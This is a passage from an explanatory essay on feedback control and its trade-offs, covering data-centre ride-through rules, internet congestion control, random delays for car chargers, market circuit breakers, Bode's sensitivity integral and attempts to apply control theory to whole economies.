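Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at AWS, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so their equipment responded together, much like the stop-loss orders in the flash crash. People played no part in the loop during the seconds when the load disappeared, but they had chosen the settings years earlier. They also decided when to reconnect, which matters because a sudden return of so much demand could cause another disturbance.

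Regulators now want data centres to "ride through" brief disturbances, which means staying connected until they pass. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. For data centres, regulators have moved towards binding rules:

- NERC set up a task force in August 2024, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), and issued an alert in May 2026 that called for essential actions.
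- Texas made ride-through mandatory for large computing sites from August 2026.
- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC on 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year.
- NERC's first standards passed their final ballot by mid-October, as Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported.
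- In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. PJM (2026) says its own proposal aims to keep data centres connected during disturbances on transmission lines.

PJM said in August that NERC's first standards would not set minimum ride-through requirements, and that it expected those in 2027. The standards that passed the ballot cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above. They would not cover forty sites of 45 megawatts each, but if those sites used the same settings, they could remove 1,800 megawatts of demand at once, more than the grid lost in July 2024.

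## Damping a loop, and what damping costs

Requiring data centres to stay connected through a brief voltage dip removes one harmful response from a feedback loop. Designers can also change how strongly a controller corrects, what it measures and when it acts. They can vary the people and devices that respond to it, or stop the loop. Each remedy suits some kinds of instability and can make others worse.

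### Gain, smoothing and dead bands

Lowering the gain is the simplest way to stop swings that a loop creates itself, but it also makes the loop slower to correct errors. With a gain of 0.1, the simple loop with no delay takes about seven steps to halve an error.

A low gain is also the wrong cure for a runaway. Suppose an error grows by 20 percent a step if nobody acts on it, and the controller responds one step late:

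next error = 1.2 × present error − k × (error one step ago)

This loop settles only if the gain k is between 0.2 and 1. Below 0.2 the corrections are too weak to stop the growth, and above 1 they cause growing swings. An operator who responds to trouble by lowering the gain from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore makes a stable loop run away.

Smoothing reduces noise, as the averaging in Minnesota's toll does, but it adds delay. If each correction in the simple loop is the gain k times the average of the last m errors, the method used earlier gives a stability limit of k = 2m × sin²(90°/m).

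| Readings averaged | Random noise that remains | Highest stable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 71% | 2 |
| 3 | 58% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 41% | 0.80 |
| 12 | 29% | 0.41 |

Averaging two readings reduces noise in this loop without reducing stability, but each further reduction in noise makes the loop less stable. A controller with a gain of 1 and no averaging removes an error in a single step. If the same controller averages five readings, its swings grow.

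A dead band is a range of small errors that a controller ignores to avoid constant switching. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, which reduces wear on the boiler. The loop is open inside the band, so the room's temperature drifts between the two limits all day. This is acceptable in one house, but a dead band becomes dangerous when many devices share the same switching point, as Germany's solar inverters did at 50.2 hertz.

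### Timing and variety

Slower updates help when a controller acts again before its last action has had any effect, as with the toll that resets every minute although drivers take ten minutes to respond. But the controller then can't respond to a crash until the next update. Long intervals can also make a loop far too slow. Bitcoin Cash, for example, might have waited twenty weeks for its first regular adjustment. And a big change at a fixed hour gives everyone a reason to act at that hour.

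Randomised timing spreads these synchronised surges over time without reducing their total, and it slows useful responses as much as harmful ones.

Variety among the people or devices that respond also reduces synchronisation, provided they differ in whatever makes them move together. In the simulated market of AI advisers, varying the risk settings reduced the extreme falls, but varying the AI providers did not. Variety is a drawback in an emergency, when an operator may want every heater on the network to switch off at once but has a dozen designs that respond at different speeds.

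A hard stop breaks the loop. It is the remedy for runaways and cascades that move too fast for gentler measures, but it can also start a cascade, as it did in the Spanish blackout.

### Congestion control on the internet

A computer sends data over the internet in small packets, waits for acknowledgements, and resends any packet that goes unacknowledged for too long. This system began to fail in October 1986, when the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the sending computers' software.

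The main fault was in the timer that decided when to resend a packet. As a network fills, journey times become longer and far more variable. At 75 percent of capacity, they should vary by a factor of sixteen. The usual timer waited for twice the average journey time, which was long enough only up to about 30 percent of capacity. Beyond that, senders resent packets that were merely late. The extra copies filled the network further and made more packets late, which is the same positive feedback that keeps an overloaded server overloaded.

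Jacobson and Karels rewrote the senders' software and left the network itself alone. Their main changes were these:

- The timer estimates how much journey times vary as well as their average, so it rarely mistakes a late packet for a lost one.
- If a packet fails repeatedly, the sender waits exponentially longer before each new attempt.
- A new connection starts with one packet in transit and adds another for every acknowledgement. This "slow start" doubles the number in transit each round trip, so reaching 64 takes only six round trips. Without it, a computer on a fast local network could send a burst at 200 times the rate that the long-distance line could carry.
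- When a packet goes missing, the sender takes this as a sign of congestion and halves the number of packets it keeps in transit. Otherwise it adds one packet per round trip.

The sharp cut follows from a simple model of a queue:

load now = new traffic + γ × (load one interval ago)

Here γ is the share of the last interval's load that carries over as leftover packets and retransmissions. When the network is congested, γ is large and the queue can grow exponentially. Senders then have to cut back at least as fast as the queue grows, so they must cut by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of packets.

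The increase has to be slow because a network is much easier to fill than to clear. A queue shrinks only while packets arrive more slowly than the line can carry them. If senders also increased by a percentage, they would overshoot the limit repeatedly, and Jacobson and Karels warn that the result would oscillate wildly.

Adding a fixed amount and cutting by half also leads senders towards equal shares, even though none knows how many others there are. Suppose a line can hold 100 packets, and sender A has 80 in transit while sender B has 10. Each adds one packet per round trip, which leaves the gap between them at 70. When the total exceeds 100, both halve the number they have in transit, and the gap falls to 35.

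| Packets in transit | Start | Before 1st cut | Before 2nd | Before 3rd | Before 4th | Before 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 54.5 | 52.3 |
| B | 10 | 16 | 33 | 41.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |

Growth leaves the gap between A's and B's shares unchanged and each cut halves it, so the shares converge. If both instead grew by the same percentage, A's share would stay eight times B's. The computer scientists Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain published a proof of this convergence in 1989. The proof assumes that all senders learn of the congestion at the same time. In practice, a sender with a shorter round trip adds packets more often and gets more than an equal share.

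The total still oscillates under this design. In the example, it falls to about 50 after every cut and takes 25 round trips to climb back, so on average a quarter of the line's capacity goes unused. Real networks do better because they hold spare packets in queues and because thousands of senders seldom cut at the same time, but the queues make packets take longer to arrive.

The method also depends on congestion being the only cause of lost packets. Jacobson and Karels calculated that random damage would begin to hold a sender back once it destroyed about 3 packets in every w², where w is the number in transit. They were concerned about how this would scale. The threshold is about 5 percent with 8 packets in transit, but only three in a million with 1,000. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes a later improvement, which began with a design called Vegas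 in 1994. Some senders now also treat longer packet travel times as a warning, so they can slow down before any packets are lost.

The original design had less theory behind it than its success might suggest. Jacobson and Karels stated the rule of small, constant increases "without justification", pointed to analyses by others, and noted that with an unlimited number of users even exponential waiting can't guarantee stability. The best evidence that the design works is that the internet has since grown enormously without a return of the general collapses of the 1980s, although faster lines helped too. It also helps that most senders use software that backs off, because a sender that never halved its traffic would take the room that the others gave up.

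### Random delays for car chargers

Since 30 June 2022, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) have required new home and workplace chargers in England, Scotland and Wales to wait for a random time before they start charging or change their rate. By default the wait can be anything up to 600 seconds, and the charger draws a new one, to the nearest second, each time. It must also be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely, so the government could lengthen the delay later without anyone replacing a charger.

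The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) explains the purpose. If large numbers of chargers switched together when a cheap rate begins or when power returns after a cut, the sudden change in demand could destabilise the grid. Another part of the same regulations makes such a surge more likely, because chargers generally come with preset hours that avoid 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. This makes 10 p.m. an obvious time for many of them to start.

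Suppose a million cars start charging at 10 p.m. at 7 kilowatts each. Without a delay, demand jumps by 7,000 megawatts. With the default delay it rises by about 700 megawatts a minute, and with the longest one by about 230. In all three cases the total rise is 7,000 megawatts, because cars charge for hours. The delay gives power stations time to follow the rise, but the grid still needs enough power stations to meet the peak.

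Some chargers also help balance the grid by responding within seconds when its frequency changes. A random delay would prevent such a fast response, so the regulations exempt them. Owners can also cancel the delay, for example to charge at once before an urgent trip.

That last exemption turned out to be a weak point. Some companies read it as permission to let owners switch the delay off permanently. In December 2025 the government proposed to close the gap, in *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), by allowing owners to cancel the delay only for one charging session at a time. It also proposed to:

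- replace the 2021 regulations with a single set of rules for chargers, electric heating and home batteries, with most requirements for heating and batteries starting on 31 December 2027
- let the firms that control many devices remotely adjust the length of the delay, and drop the delay when a device is following their instructions
- recommend random restarts after a power cut, and make them compulsory later, with a target of 2029

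These proposals would shift some of the responsibility for staggering demand from each device to the firm that controls it. A firm can spread out its devices' demand more effectively than random timing can, but one faulty instruction could change the demand of all of them at once. The government therefore planned licence conditions that require firms to protect the grid's stability.

Manufacturers have objected through their trade association, BEAMA. Its *SSES ESA Consultation Response Covering Letter* argues that people already plug in their cars at random times, and that a delay can stop a household from making full use of its solar panels. Heating and Ventilating, a trade publication, reports that BEAMA also wants home heating left out. The argument about random times is right for drivers who start charging as soon as they get home, since nothing coordinates them with their neighbours.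 It doesn't apply to chargers that wait for a cheap rate, which are the ones that cause the surge.

### Stopping a market

A circuit breaker halts trading across a whole market once prices have fallen by a set amount. The United States introduced one after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent, except late in the afternoon. At 20 percent the market closes for the day. The halt gives buyers time to check the news and find money, as the five-second pause did on a small scale in 2010. In March 2020 the market reached the 7 percent stop on four days but did not reach 13 percent on any of them.

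China's circuit breaker, by contrast, lasted only four trading days. It took effect on 1 January 2016 and halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5 percent by early afternoon, and it reached the 7 percent limit within minutes of reopening. On Thursday both halts came within half an hour of the opening, and the market traded for only about a quarter of an hour all day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, blaming a "magnet effect" in which investors hurry to sell before a halt and so bring it on.

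Each investor has a rational motive to sell before a circuit breaker halts trading. If you may need your money this afternoon and the index is down 6 percent, selling now at a poor price is better than being locked in until tomorrow. Hui Chen and colleagues, in "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", modeled a market where this happens. Their breaker narrowed the daily price range, but it also made prices more volatile and raised the chance of hitting the threshold as the market neared it.

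The evidence from real markets is mixed. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange by David Cho and colleagues found that share prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit on a day's movement, but it found only weak signs of a similar effect at the lower limit, where panic selling would show. The American halts of 2020 didn't set off a rush to the next threshold. China's thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart and the second closed the market, whereas the American ones are 6 points apart and the second brings only another short pause. That difference probably mattered a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation. China's currency was falling that week, a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and prices kept falling later in January without the breaker.

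A kill switch is narrower, because it stops only the orders from a single firm or program. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended trades into the market and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A switch that cut the firm off in the first minute would have prevented most of the loss. But the switch leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, and if the firm was one of the main buyers, the market also loses that demand.

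In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether authorities need a way to "limit or stop trading market-wide" when malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. She presented this as a question for the Bank of England's research, along with whether designers could build public policy aims into the objectives of AI trading agents.

An ordinary circuit breaker already covers a crash caused by AI, because it responds to prices, whoever is selling. A stop for AI alone would let people keep trading, but exchanges would need a reliable way to identify AI orders, and the stop would remove AI buyers along with AI sellers. Software can also sell before the threshold is reached, for the same reason people do, and it can do so in milliseconds. If regulators build such a stop, the Chinese case suggests keeping the first halt short and setting the next threshold well beyond the first.

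### Bode's integral

All these remedies trade one problem for another, and for one large class of loops this trade is unavoidable, by a theorem about a loop's sensitivity, S. For a disturbance that rises and falls at a given frequency, S is the size of the error with the controller on divided by its size with the controller off. An S of 0.1 means the controller removes nine-tenths of the error, and an S of 2 means it doubles the error.

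In 1945 Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published the result now known as Bode's sensitivity integral:

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the controller shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them, so the two areas have to cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pressing the bed down in one place raises it in another. The basic version holds under these conditions:

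- The loop is linear, meaning that twice the disturbance produces twice the response, and its behaviour doesn't change over time.
- It measures one quantity and controls it with one signal.
- Neither the controller nor the process it controls would run away if left alone, and the two together are stable.
- The response around the loop fades quickly at high frequencies, at least in proportion to the square of the frequency.

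A similar theorem covers software that acts at regular intervals. It applies to the simple loop with a one-step delay, and the table shows that loop's sensitivity at two gains.

| Time for one full swing of the disturbance | 60 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps | 6 steps | 3 steps | 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S at a gain of 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| S at a gain of 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

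The higher gain suppresses slow disturbances about three times better, but it also produces the tenfold amplification of six-step disturbances described earlier. The average of ln S across all frequencies is exactly zero at both gains, so tuning can shift the amplification to other frequencies but can't remove it.

In the continuous version, a designer could in principle spread the amplification too thinly to notice over an endless range of high frequencies. Real sensors, motors and people are too slow for that, so the amplification must fit within a limited range. Automatic Control LTH's *Fundamental Limitations* (2019), a lecture from Lund University, includes time delays among the limits that apply whatever controller an engineer chooses.

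A good designer therefore puts the amplification at frequencies where few disturbances occur. If a toll resets every five minutes, the six-step swing lasts half an hour, and a high gain may be safe on a road where no disturbance recurs every half hour. It would be a bad choice next to a ferry terminal with a sailing every 30 minutes. The designer can also use information from outside the loop. The theorem limits what a controller can do by reacting to errors, but a controller that has the ferry timetable can raise the toll before the cars arrive.

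### When the process runs away by itself

The trade is worse if the process is unstable without its controller. The integral then equals π times the sum of the process's growth rates, instead of zero, so the loop must enlarge disturbances more than it shrinks them. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) cites the control engineer Gunter Stein's name for this kind of law, the "conservation of sensitivity dirt", because a designer can move the dirt from one frequency to another but not remove it.

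The extra amount depends on speed. Suppose an error doubles every T minutes if nobody acts, and the fastest swings the loop can respond to take P minutes. By the integral, the loop must then multiply some disturbances by at least 2^(P/2T). If the error doubles every 10 minutes, this minimum is a tolerable 1.2 or so for a loop that can respond to 5-minute swings, but it rises to 2 for a loop limited to 20-minute swings and 8 for one limited to 60-minute swings. A better algorithm cannot lower these minimums while the loop remains linear and reacts only to errors. The options are to speed up the whole loop, including its slowest part, or to make the process less unstable.

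Stein (2003) writes in *Respect the unstable*, which began as a lecture in 1989, that most of the dangerous uses of automatic control involve processes that run away too fast for a person to control by hand. The controller is then essential to safety, because nobody can take over if it fails. Stein also stresses that such a loop is stable only within limits, since every controller has a largest possible action. Take the error that grows by 20 percent a step, and suppose the controller can correct at most 3 units per step. An error of 14 grows to 16.8, and the largest correction brings it down to 13.8, so the loop can recover. An error of 16 grows to 19.2 and comes down only to 16.2. The controller cannot bring back any error above 15.

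One of Stein's examples is the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. In April 1986 its operators were running it at low power, where extra steam in the core sped up the reaction, and they had already pulled out almost all the control rods. When the power began to climb, they had few of the usual ways left to slow the reaction. According to an abstract of Stein's article, inadequate control of unstable systems has led to deaths.

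### Robust to expected shocks, fragile to others

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a broader version of this trade-off in 1999 and developed it in "Complexity and Robustness" (2002). They argue that systems which people or evolution have tuned to cope with common disturbances become "robust, yet fragile", meaning that they handle those disturbances very well but rare or new ones very badly. Their best-known model is a forest whose manager cuts firebreaks where sparks usually land. The forest grows dense and productive and loses little in an ordinary year, but a fire in an unusual place can burn a huge area.

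For example, a manager might have 4 kilometres of firebreak to divide between two woods, with 90 percent of fires starting in the east wood. The area each fire burns, in hectares, is 100 divided by the kilometres of firebreak in that wood. The best division is 3 kilometres in the east and 1 in the west, which gives an average loss of 40 hectares per fire, compared with 50 for an equal division. If the climate shifts so that 90 percent of fires start in the west, the average loss rises to about 93 hectares under the optimised division but stays at 50 under the equal one.

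Bode's integral is a theorem, so it has no exceptions within its conditions, whereas "robust, yet fragile" is a generalisation. Carlson and Doyle derive it mathematically in particular models and support it with examples such as aircraft and living cells, but there is no proof that every well-tuned system has a hidden weakness of matching size. Sometimes an engineer can fix a weakness with almost no drawback. For example, gradual disconnection made Germany's inverters safer for the grid and took little away from their owners.

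The generalisation is still useful for finding trouble, because it directs attention to whatever the designers assumed would stay the same. The designers of Germany's inverters assumed that solar power would remain rare, and Jacobson and Karels assumed that packets are seldom lost by accident.

### Operators who have to take over

Many designs rely on people for the shocks that the software can't handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often disappoints in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which draws mainly on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the rest, which are the hardest. The operator also has to watch the automatic system for hours while nothing happens, though research on attention had found that people can't do this effectively for more than about half an hour.

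The skills needed to take over fade without practice. An operator who ran the plant by hand for years will manage for a while, but the next generation may never have run it by hand. A well-designed controller can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so the operator learns of the problem only when the controller can no longer compensate and the plant is already in an abnormal state. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

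Her argument is another generalisation, based on experience and psychological research. The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 fits it closely. Ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who had little experience of flying by hand at that height, stalled an aircraft that was otherwise working. All 228 people on board died. But when Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots' ability to read the instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact, even where they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. So thinking skills may fade before manual ones, and a plant that trains its operators only in which buttons to press could miss this.

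Training can't help if the loop leaves no time to act. Breeden says that relying on a person to approve everything AI agents do is unlikely to be realistic. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of agents can fail. When a failure takes minutes or hours, as in the later stages of the Amazon outage, practised engineers make a difference. Operators can get that practice by running the system by hand at quiet times, as some airlines encourage their pilots to do, though the system will run a little worse on those days.

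## Does control theory apply to whole societies?

Each loop described so far has a limited job, such as keeping a road clear or a network running. Since the 1940s, some engineers and social scientists have applied the same theory to economies, governments and the world as a whole. One could use it to argue against automation in general:

1. A society and the software that steers it form a feedback system.
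2. The delays in this system are long and its gains are rising.
3. Nobody has a reliable model of the whole loop.
4. Feedback systems of this kind tend to be unstable.
5. Therefore, more automated control makes society less stable.

The four premises are true of some loops, but the argument needs them to be true of a whole society.

### Is a society a single loop?

Stevens describes society as a single feedback loop. Workers, farms and factories are the process, decision-makers and investors are the controller, and the news media are the sensor. He argues that false news inverts the feedback signal and exaggeration amplifies it, the two things that make an engineered control loop unstable. But he doesn't say how to measure the signal, how long it takes to travel round the loop, or how much exaggeration a society could withstand.

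Tzafestas (2018), in *Feedback Control in Life and Society*, finds feedback throughout human societies, but notes that the mathematics is sometimes incomplete and is harder to apply to them than to machines. One difficulty is that many quantities change together. According to *American Scientist*, a measure that helps farmers may hurt people who buy food, yet policymakers often speak as if a single dial controlled the economy.

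Whether all these quantities belong to one system depends on how strongly they affect each other. A toll near Seattle has no noticeable effect on heaters in Madrid, so an engineer can study them separately. Other links are stronger than they look. When a directory entry at Amazon went blank, it affected people calling unrelated companies. The first premise is therefore true of many loops, but someone would have to measure the links across a whole society to know whether it holds there.

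### Long delays and rising gains

In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch described a government much as one might describe a gunner tracking an aircraft. He used four quantities:

- Load: how far and how fast the situation is changing.
- Lag: the time between news of a change and the government's response.
- Gain: how much the government changes course in response.
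- Lead: how far ahead it can correctly predict the situation.

A government copes better if load and lag are small and lead is large, while a higher gain helps only up to a point. Suppose a new factory brings 100 families a month to a town with no spare homes. The load is 100 homes a month, the lag might be two years, and the lead is how early the council learned about the factory. Deutsch suggested asking about these quantities in real governments, but he didn't measure them, and no obvious unit of load would cover both a housing shortage and a war.

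Okun (1972), in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism*, quotes three lags in economic policy that Milton Friedman listed in 1953: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Automation mainly shortens the first two. If the three lags last three, six and twelve months, software that eliminated the first two would still leave a delay of twelve months.

The evidence that gains are rising is mixed. Home batteries should make electricity demand respond more sharply to price, and data centres have disconnected from the grid at the same time because they shared settings. But Germany lowered the gain of its solar inverters by changing the rules. Nobody has measured a gain for society as a whole, so nobody can show that it is rising.

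### Models of cities and of the world

The most ambitious attempts to model the whole loop came from Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His *Urban Dynamics* (1969) simulated 250 years in the life of a city. In the model, building homes for the poor made the city worse off because it attracted more people than the city had jobs for. Critics objected that the model let unlimited numbers of people move between the city and the rest of the country. The model did not count poor families after they left, so driving them out could look like an improvement.

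Jay Forrester's *World Dynamics* (1971) linked population, investment, farming, natural resources and pollution in one model. In its main simulation, the world's population peaked early in the twenty-first century and then fell as resources ran short. The economist William Nordhaus replied in 1973 with an article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He objected that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from evidence and had left out technical progress and prices. He also objected that better living standards raised birth rates in the model, although richer countries had lower birth rates. Forrester and his colleagues answered that Nordhaus had compared a single relationship with data that reflected several at once.

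A group at the University of Sussex found that small yearly improvements in resources and pollution control could prevent the collapse. I think this criticism is the most damaging because it shows that the conclusion depended on an assumption nobody had measured.

Past data may not show how strongly a policy works either. *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (Peston, 1972) demonstrates this with a simple economy in which the government responds to this year's output and affects next year's. If the government responds as well as possible, policy and the following year's output have a correlation of zero, because policy has removed the predictable changes in output. A policy that has no effect can produce the same correlation. Research on Minnesota's toll had a similar problem, because traffic and price kept changing each other.

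### Chile's control room

Project Cybersyn was an attempt to build such a loop for the state-owned part of Chile's economy. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over many companies and in 1971 hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help coordinate them. Factories were to report daily figures, such as output and absences, by telex. Software in Santiago would check the figures for unusual changes and alert the factory's managers. If they failed to solve the problem within an agreed time, the alert would go to the next level up.

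The telex network worked, and the government used it in October 1972 to move supplies during a strike by truck owners. Engineers also wrote the statistical software and built a prototype control room. But the historian Eden Medina reports that by May 1973 only about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined the system to any degree, and that the control room was never regularly used. The economic simulator was still experimental when a military coup ended the project that September.

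The strike shows that fast communication helped in an emergency. It did not test the loop, because nobody ran the complete system long enough to see whether production became steadier or began to swing. Cybersyn also falls outside the definition of automated control infrastructure, because its software raised warnings and people made the decisions.

These cases support the premise that no reliable model of a whole society exists. A 2009 American Scientist article adds that its author knew of nobody who routinely calculated how close economic policy was to instability. However, a controller can work without a complete model, as congestion control on the internet does.

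### People who anticipate the rule

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to past behaviour can mislead a government that is about to change its policy, because people will change their behaviour too. One of his examples is a tax credit for investment. Suppose a firm plans to buy a $1 million machine as the economy slows, but expects the government to offer a 10 percent credit if the slump gets worse. It could save $100,000 by waiting. If many firms wait, investment falls and the slump gets worse. Past data from one unexpected credit would show only that investment rose afterwards.

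In control terms, the Lucas critique is that the process changes when the designer changes the controller, so a gain measured under one rule may be wrong under the next. Gresham College's *Fine Tuning Out of Control* describes how monetary policy turned from a simple control problem into a game between people who anticipate policy, central banks with imperfect information and governments that want to stay in power.

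American Scientist replies that circular influence is ordinary in control theory. Every controller affects the process that affects it, and if the loop is stable, the two settle together. This is a good answer to the idea that people and policymakers must outguess each other forever, but the designer still has to find the new gain before switching to the new rule.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead people look. Ray Fair tested versions of a model of the American economy in which people based their decisions on predictions of future policy, and his results suggested that such behaviour was uncommon. Studies by Glenn Rudebusch at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had similar results. Few households would gain much from predicting an interest-rate decision, but the Bitcoin Cash miners learned within weeks to exploit a public rule. The critique therefore probably matters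 most where software follows a public rule and the people it controls also have software.

In its extreme form, the critique weakens the argument against automation. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) describes a 1975 model by Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace in which people learn the central bank's rule and allow for it completely, so a predictable policy has no effect on output or employment. If real economies worked this way, a predictable rule could neither steady output nor destabilize it.

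### How stabilisation can cause cycles

A. W. H. Phillips, a New Zealand electrical engineer who became an economist, demonstrated a seven-foot machine at the London School of Economics in 1949. Coloured water flowing through its tanks and tubes represented money moving round the economy. In a 1954 article, he worked out mathematically how a government should respond when output falls. If it responded only to the current shortfall, part of the shortfall remained. Responding also to the shortfall accumulated over time, known as integral action, removed the rest but tended to cause cycles. Adding a response to the shortfall's rate of change could damp those cycles.

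A simplified version shows the cycles. Suppose private spending falls permanently, which takes 1 percent off output in the first quarter. Half of any gap between output and its target carries over to the next quarter, because people who have lost income spend less. The government uses integral action with a gain of k:

next gap = 0.5 × present gap + present stimulus − 1

next stimulus = present stimulus − k × present gap

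The table shows the gap in percent.

| Quarter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| k = 0.2 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| k = 0.6 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −2.2 | −0.3 |

The gentle policy overshoots slightly and then settles. The strong policy looks better after a year, but by then it has started a growing two-year cycle of booms and slumps, even though private spending fell only once. The limit for k here is 0.5.

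In a second article in 1957, Phillips used electronic simulators to show that a policy could succeed or fail depending on how its effects were spread over time. He concluded that economists needed to know much more before they could recommend detailed policies. Later work has built on his rules. *Stabilization Theory and Policy*, an Economica article, relates them to the rules that economists now derive by optimisation.

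In *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, Cooper and Fischer (1972) found that longer lags made their model economy more likely to be stable under a given policy, but longer delays made the simple loop in the earlier sections less stable. Part of the reason is that a policy in their model begins to work at once and its effect builds up gradually, whereas in the simple loop it has no effect until the delay is over. The table compares the highest stable gain in an economy where half of any gap carries over and policy responds to the previous quarter's gap. Gain here means the eventual effect of the policy setting, if it stayed in place, for each point of the gap.

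| Average lag | None | 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect starts at once and builds up | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| The whole effect arrives late | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |

When a policy's effect builds up gradually, less of it arrives in each quarter, so the government has time to see the result and adjust. A real policy probably combines delayed and gradual effects. A cut in interest rates may lower some mortgage payments within a month, while a firm takes a year to plan a new factory. So the length of the delay alone doesn't prove that a loop is unstable.

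Cooper and Fischer found that unpredictable lags are a better argument for caution. In their model, when lags varied unpredictably, the best policy responded less strongly to changes in output. Even then, a weak correction always led to smaller swings in output than no correction, provided the economy gradually returned to normal by itself.

### Friedman's condition

A policy can also do harm without making anything unstable. Friedman (1966), in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, an essay first published in English in 1953, gives the condition. Let X be national income as it would be without the policy, and Y the amount that the policy adds or takes away. Actual income is X + Y, and the variance of a sum is

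variance of (X + Y) = σX² + σY² + 2ρσXσY

where σX and σY are the standard deviations of X and Y, and ρ is the correlation between them. The policy steadies income only if this total is less than σX², which means that σY² + 2ρσXσY must be negative. Dividing by σY and rearranging gives

ρ < −σY ÷ (2σX)

To make income less variable, a policy's effects must be negatively correlated with the swings they are meant to offset, and the larger the effects, the closer the correlation must be to −1. If the effects are as large as the swings, the correlation must be below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.5, if both follow bell curves, the policy pushes in the right direction two-thirds of the time, yet income is as variable as it would be without the policy.

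Delay weakens the correlation. If income swings in a regular four-year cycle and the policy is a mirror image of that swing but arrives late, the condition limits how long the delay can be.

| Size of the policy's effects compared with the swings (σY ÷ σX) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correlation must be below | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Longest delay at which the policy still helps | 11 months | 10 months | 8 months | 5.5 months |

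Peston points out that economists use "destabilising" both for a policy that increases variance and for one that makes a stable system unstable, although these are very different. The argument against automation has the same ambiguity. Its fourth premise is about loops whose swings grow, but a reader may take "less stable" in the conclusion to mean only that life becomes more volatile.

Friedman believed the lags of monetary policy were too long and variable to meet his condition, and proposed that the money supply grow at a fixed rate instead. Okun replied that nobody had specified the conditions under which a fixed setting would be best. He thought those conditions would include an economy that quickly returns to a good path by itself, and knowledge of policy's effects that is reliable for the long run but not for the short run.

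Simulations have not settled whether a fixed rule for money growth works better than discretionary policy. According to Bordo and Schwartz, who favour a fixed rule, Friedman found that such a rule would have worked better than actual American policy between the world wars. Most studies of the years from the Second World War to the mid-1960s found that actual policy did better than a rule of 3 or 4 percent growth. A study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s favoured the rule again. Christopher Sims, whose work American Scientist describes, simulated the 1930s economy with the modern Federal Reserve's policies and the modern economy with 1930s policies, and found that swapping the policies made little difference. All such simulations are open to the Lucas critique, because people might have behaved differently under the other policy.

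### Loops that work for decades

Many feedback loops have run for decades without growing swings. Power grids constantly correct their frequency, and internet congestion control has worked since the late 1980s. Unemployment insurance also steadies an economy, because payments rise when people lose their jobs and fall when they find work, without a new law each time.

Control theory does not predict that loops like these must fail. The simple loop is stable at any delay if its gain is low enough, so the fourth premise is not always true. More automation can also steady a system, as the single automated car did on the ring road.

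But the feedback loops that have lasted are a biased sample, because operators notice growing swings and then repair or remove the loop that causes them, as Bitcoin Cash's developers did after three and a half months. Operators are less likely to catch hidden dangers. German solar inverters gave no sign of trouble for years while the number that would switch off together kept growing.

### Who chooses the set point?

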